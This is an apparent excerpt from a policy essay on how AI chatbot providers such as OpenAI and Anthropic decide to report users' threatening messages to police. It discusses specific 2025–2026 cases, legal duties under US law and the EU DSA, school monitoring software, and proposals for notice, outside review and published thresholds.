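OpenAI's vice president of global policy described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the case. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

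OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. The letter dates this change to "several months ago", so it probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI already had a banned account on file that met its new criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention rechecking old cases. A provider that lowers its threshold should recheck the accounts it has already banned for violence, which would be few compared with all its users.

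The case is awkward for people who see human review as the main safeguard. The classifier correctly flagged the account, and a person examined it. If the reviewers applied OpenAI's threshold correctly, a second reviewer would have reached the same result. This fits Douek's argument that the most important decisions come before any individual case.

The case counts equally against the view that banning a dangerous user is enough, because the ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. A banned user also learns that the company has noticed, and if they move to another service, the company can no longer see whether the threats are getting worse.

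Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. Suppose OpenAI had banned 1,000 similar accounts that summer, and one belonged to a future killer. Referring them all to the police would have meant reporting 999 people who were never going to attack anyone, and officers would still have had to identify the one who was. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the number of similar accounts or describe what the user wrote, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold was too high or the reviewers misjudged the messages.

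### The companies' own thresholds

The US Stored Communications Act lets a company voluntarily give a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on one of the Florida cases, points out that the Act doesn't set specific safety standards for doing so. Each company therefore largely chooses its own threshold for disclosure.

Before OpenAI reports what it considers an imminent and credible risk to others, staff investigate the case in more depth using "structured criteria", which the company doesn't list. Mental health experts help with difficult cases. According to Huxiu, OpenAI does not report users who are a danger only to themselves.

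Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than OpenAI's. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), it allows disclosure that the company believes is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so a user who talked about burning down an empty warehouse next year could fall within Anthropic's policy but not OpenAI's.

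OpenAI's policy says that people can appeal enforcement decisions, but it doesn't say whether a referral to the police counts as one. It also doesn't say whether the company ever tells users about a referral, which they would need to know about to appeal it.

OpenAI's 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 come to about two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI did say that referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support.

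OpenAI publishes more about the requests it receives from governments than about the reports it makes on its own initiative. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests for user data and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests in the first half of 2026 but gives no figure for the company's own reports. OpenAI can review and refuse an official's request for data, but nobody outside the company checks whether a disclosure is justified when OpenAI initiates it.

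### Arrests and searches after a flag

In September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman over messages to Claude. According to the arrest report that Constantin describes, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and a day later that she had a new gun. The report says Anthropic's monitoring detected the messages, and a human review team read them because they were so severe, then told law enforcement. The sheriff said the woman later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

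All of this information comes from the police. Anthropic had not commented publicly, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that the company had not confirmed the case. An investigator's summary of how Anthropic's system works may be accurate, but it is second-hand, and it doesn't show how long the reviewers spent on her messages or whether they read the rest of her conversations.

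Anthropic was more open about a San Francisco case, which Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) describes from local reporting. A man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking. In South Korea, police searched a man's home after he threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, according to an AFP story in New Vision, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that he said Claude's answers had annoyed him and he had "cursed at it as a joke".

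| Case in 2026 | What police, courts or the press report | What the company has said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | Anthropic told police that a user intended to kill its employees | Its safeguards process had worked "as intended" | Account banned; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Lee County, September | Reviewers at Anthropic reported threats against a sheriff's office | No public comment by early October | Arrest and a felony charge |
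| Namyangju, South Korea, November | Anthropic passed a threat to the FBI, which told Korean police | No statement in AFP's story | Police found nothing hazardous |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil | OpenAI passed on a farmer's messages about killing his son | It linked to a report of the case as a successful referral | 54 days in custody; he denies guilt |

AFP reported that the Korean police had closed their case, but Radar Digital cites a Korean newspaper that said the authorities were still considering whether the man was criminally liable.

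A referral can also be clearly justified. In May 2026, police in Palm Beach County, Florida, arrested a 25-year-old who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had described a plan to wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and shoot her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI told the FBI. He had also been harassing her from temporary phone numbers, so detectives could compare the chats with her screenshots of his messages. He pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Warning him before the referral could have put her in greater danger.

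These cases suggest that police should receive the whole conversation. An officer who read the Palm Beach file said it contained the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint. If the novelist's question about poisoning Martin's business partner reached the police without the replies, officers might not see that she and the chatbot had spent an hour discussing chapter three.

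A company also needs an independent check when it is the target of the threat, because people who feel threatened are poorly placed to judge whether an angry customer is joking. In the San Francisco and South Korea cases, Anthropic operated the system that detected the threat, decided how serious it was and was the potential victim. Its staff had good reason to be afraid. According to Brinsa, security guards stopped a man in its lobby days after the San Francisco messages.

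There was often time for such a check. The San Francisco user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The Korean police visited eight days after the message, although some of that time was spent passing the case between countries. Giving an outside reviewer a few hours to decide would not have added much delay. If someone says he is driving to a school with a gun, the company should call the police before any outside review.

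An arrest or conviction is also weak evidence that the user was going to attack anyone. The Florida statute in the Lee County case makes the threat itself a crime if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person view it. The woman's lawyer could argue that she was writing to software, and prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats. On that reasoning, human review, which protects users from a classifier's mistakes, would also help make a private outburst a criminal threat.

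### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Providers make far more reports about child sexual abuse than about violence. OpenAI sent NCMEC an average of about 700 reports a day in the first half of 2026. If it made police referrals at the same rate in that period as in the third quarter, it sent NCMEC more than 300 reports for every police referral.

US law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Providers don't have to search for the material. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. Reporting an innocent parent in good faith carries no similar penalty, so a provider that is unsure has a strong reason to report.

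In a 2022 New York Times article, the journalist Kashmir Hill described the best-known mistaken flag. In February 2021, a San Francisco father named Mark photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the photos to his Google account, and two days after he took them, Google closed the account for "harmful content". He lost his email, his photos and his phone number, which Google also provided.

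Mark's photos were new, so hash matching could not have caught them. A classifier can detect a naked child in a new image, but the image doesn't show that a nurse asked for it. Mark explained this in his appeal, which Google rejected without giving further reasons.

Google's notice to Mark mentioned the ban but not the police. He learned of the investigation in December 2021, when officers sent him a letter with copies of the warrants they had used to search his data. The investigator had concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Google had shut off Mark's phone number and email address. Mark sent Google the police report but still didn't get his account back.

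Google defended its decision, saying that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and pointing to a family video in the account. When investigators examine the same photos and find no crime, the company should have to reconsider the ban and explain any refusal to lift it. A company may sometimes have good grounds to keep a ban after the police drop a case, for instance if they dropped it only for lack of evidence.

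The police may need a warrant to open a reported image if no employee of the company has looked at it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported after a hash match, because nobody at Google had opened them. Human review can stop a mistaken report, but it may also let the police open a file without a warrant.

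### School software and Goss v. Lopez

Chatbot companies don't publish how many of their referrals were false alarms. Some US school districts have better records because staff follow up on alerts from software that scans students' schoolwork and messages.

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, used a program called Gaggle. The Associated Press obtained the district's records and reported in 2025 that Gaggle had produced more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. In one case, the software flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and removed them from the students' accounts. Students who had kept copies were able to show that the alert was wrong.

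The officials therefore considered about a third of the alerts justified. That is much better than the 1% in the earlier example of rare threats, but the two are only loosely comparable because Gaggle also looks for signs of depression and self-harm, which are far more common than planned murders. The figures also leave out anything the software missed.

The same AP investigation described arrests, including one in Tennessee. Friends had teased a 13-year-old girl about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same day, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gave staff little chance to hear her explanation first. Gaggle's chief executive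 told AP that the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

Public schools are part of the state, so constitutional due process binds them but not OpenAI. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), students in Columbus, Ohio, challenged suspensions of up to 10 days imposed without a hearing. One of them, Dwight Lopez, said he had only been a bystander to a lunchroom disturbance. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a school must tell a student what it accuses him of and, if he denies it, explain its evidence and let him give his side.

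The hearing can be a conversation of a few minutes, and the student has no right to a lawyer or to question witnesses. The Court allowed a school to remove a student immediately if he is a continuing danger, but still required it to hear him as soon as practicable afterwards.

*Goss* covers a school's own penalties and doesn't require it to hear a student before calling the police. It also relies on a teacher who knows the student and can ask her what she meant, whereas a chatbot provider may have only an email address and an IP address that points to another country. If a message is ambiguous, the chatbot could ask whether the user is serious, but someone planning an attack could lie, so the reviewer should weigh the answer alongside other evidence.

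### The European duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the DSA makes some referrals mandatory. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It must also pass on all the relevant information it has. It reports to the EU country concerned, which could be where the suspect or the victim lives. If it can't identify that country, it reports to the country where it is based, to Europol (the EU's police agency) or to both.

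This threshold looks lower than OpenAI's, because Article 18 requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely, while OpenAI looks for a risk that is imminent and credible. If a European user had written what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote, a hosting service might have had to report it in June 2025, depending on what the messages contained. But Article 18 applies to hosting services, and it is disputed whether ChatGPT hosts users' prompts. The same question determines whether banned users are entitled to reasons.

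The duty depends on what the provider knows, so it doesn't require the provider to search for threats. According to its recitals, the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes, so a provider that scans every conversation needs a legal basis from elsewhere.

Article 18 has no provision on notifying the user, during the investigation or later. Article 10, which covers official orders for information about a user, requires the provider to tell the user about the order when it complies, or at a later time set by the authority. A user would therefore have a right to hear about data that a prosecutor demanded, but has no such right under Article 18 if the provider passed on the same data without an order.

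If a provider bans a user at the same time as it refers them to the police, Article 17 requires it to give the user reasons by the day the ban takes effect. Even if the notice left out the referral, quoting a murder threat would give a guilty user a strong hint that the police had been told. The provider could avoid this by waiting a day or two to close the account and having the chatbot refuse dangerous requests in the meantime. It should agree on the timing with the police, who may want the account closed at once.

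### Telling the user afterwards

Permanent secrecy is the simplest way to protect an investigation. It protects the Palm Beach victim well, and people whom the police visit will find out about the flag anyway. But the names of users whom the police never contact may stay in a police database in connection with a murder plot, and those users will never know to correct the record.

Delayed notice protects both groups better. Under US wiretap law, a court normally has the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the tapping ends, even if they are never charged, though it can postpone the notice for good cause. A provider could likewise notify the user after 90 days unless the police asked for a longer delay and gave a reason. If the police don't ask, the delay should end, because otherwise a forgotten case would stay secret forever.

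The notice would identify the messages, the agency that received them and the date. The novelist could then send the police her draft chapter and ask the provider to tell them it had made a mistake. If each case took an hour, notifying 200 people a quarter would take less than half of one employee's time.

Some users should wait longer for notice or never receive it. An abusive man may blame his former girlfriend for a referral she knew nothing about, and she may still be in danger after 90 days. The provider or the police should therefore consult a known target before notifying the suspect. Child-abuse cases need similar care when the suspect lives with the child.

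### Outside review of referrals

An outside body could review cases before a referral or check the company's decisions afterwards. Prior review is more practical for referrals than for bans, because OpenAI makes only about two referrals a day. One trained person on call could read each file within an hour or two, and the company could skip this step if lives were at immediate risk. The reviewer would be most useful when the company is the target.

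A review body that saw only proposed police referrals would have missed the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI never proposed a referral. The body would also need to read a sample of the accounts the company banned for violence but did not report. This would expose more private conversations to strangers, so the sample should be small and leave out names.

The body should probably not belong to the police or another government agency. If government staff read private chats without a warrant, US courts might treat that as a government search. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, though formally private, was a governmental entity or agent when it opened a user's email. A body that companies fund jointly but don't control would reduce this risk, though users may doubt its independence.

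### Publishing thresholds and results

If companies published their thresholds for reporting users to the police, users would know in advance what could get them reported. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. A company could publish these details without revealing how its classifiers work, which is the information that helps people evade them. It could also give examples of threats it would report and jokes it would not.

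Clear thresholds might also reassure people who need to talk. Huxiu compares the problem to *Tarasoff*, a California case from the 1970s that gave therapists a duty to protect people their patients seriously threatened. Patients who fear a report may hide violent thoughts and so go without help. A chatbot user who has intrusive thoughts about hurting her family, but no wish to do so, has the same worry. She can't tell from a statement like "We may share your data to prevent serious harm" whether it is safe to mention them.

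Figures on what happened after each referral would show whether a threshold is too low, but a provider would have to ask the police for them, and many forces won't reply. Suppose that in 200 referrals, the police find a real plan in 40 and no danger in 100, and don't answer in the other 60. The share of correct referrals could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Counting every arrest as a success would inflate the figure, because it would include people arrested for a joke.

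Such figures cannot show how many dangerous users the company failed to report. To show that, the company would have to compare its old bans with the names of people who later committed serious violence, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, and publish the number of matches.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. Country figures could identify people where referrals are rare, but OpenAI could group small countries together. It could still publish how many people it reported, how many the police cleared and how many of those got their accounts back.
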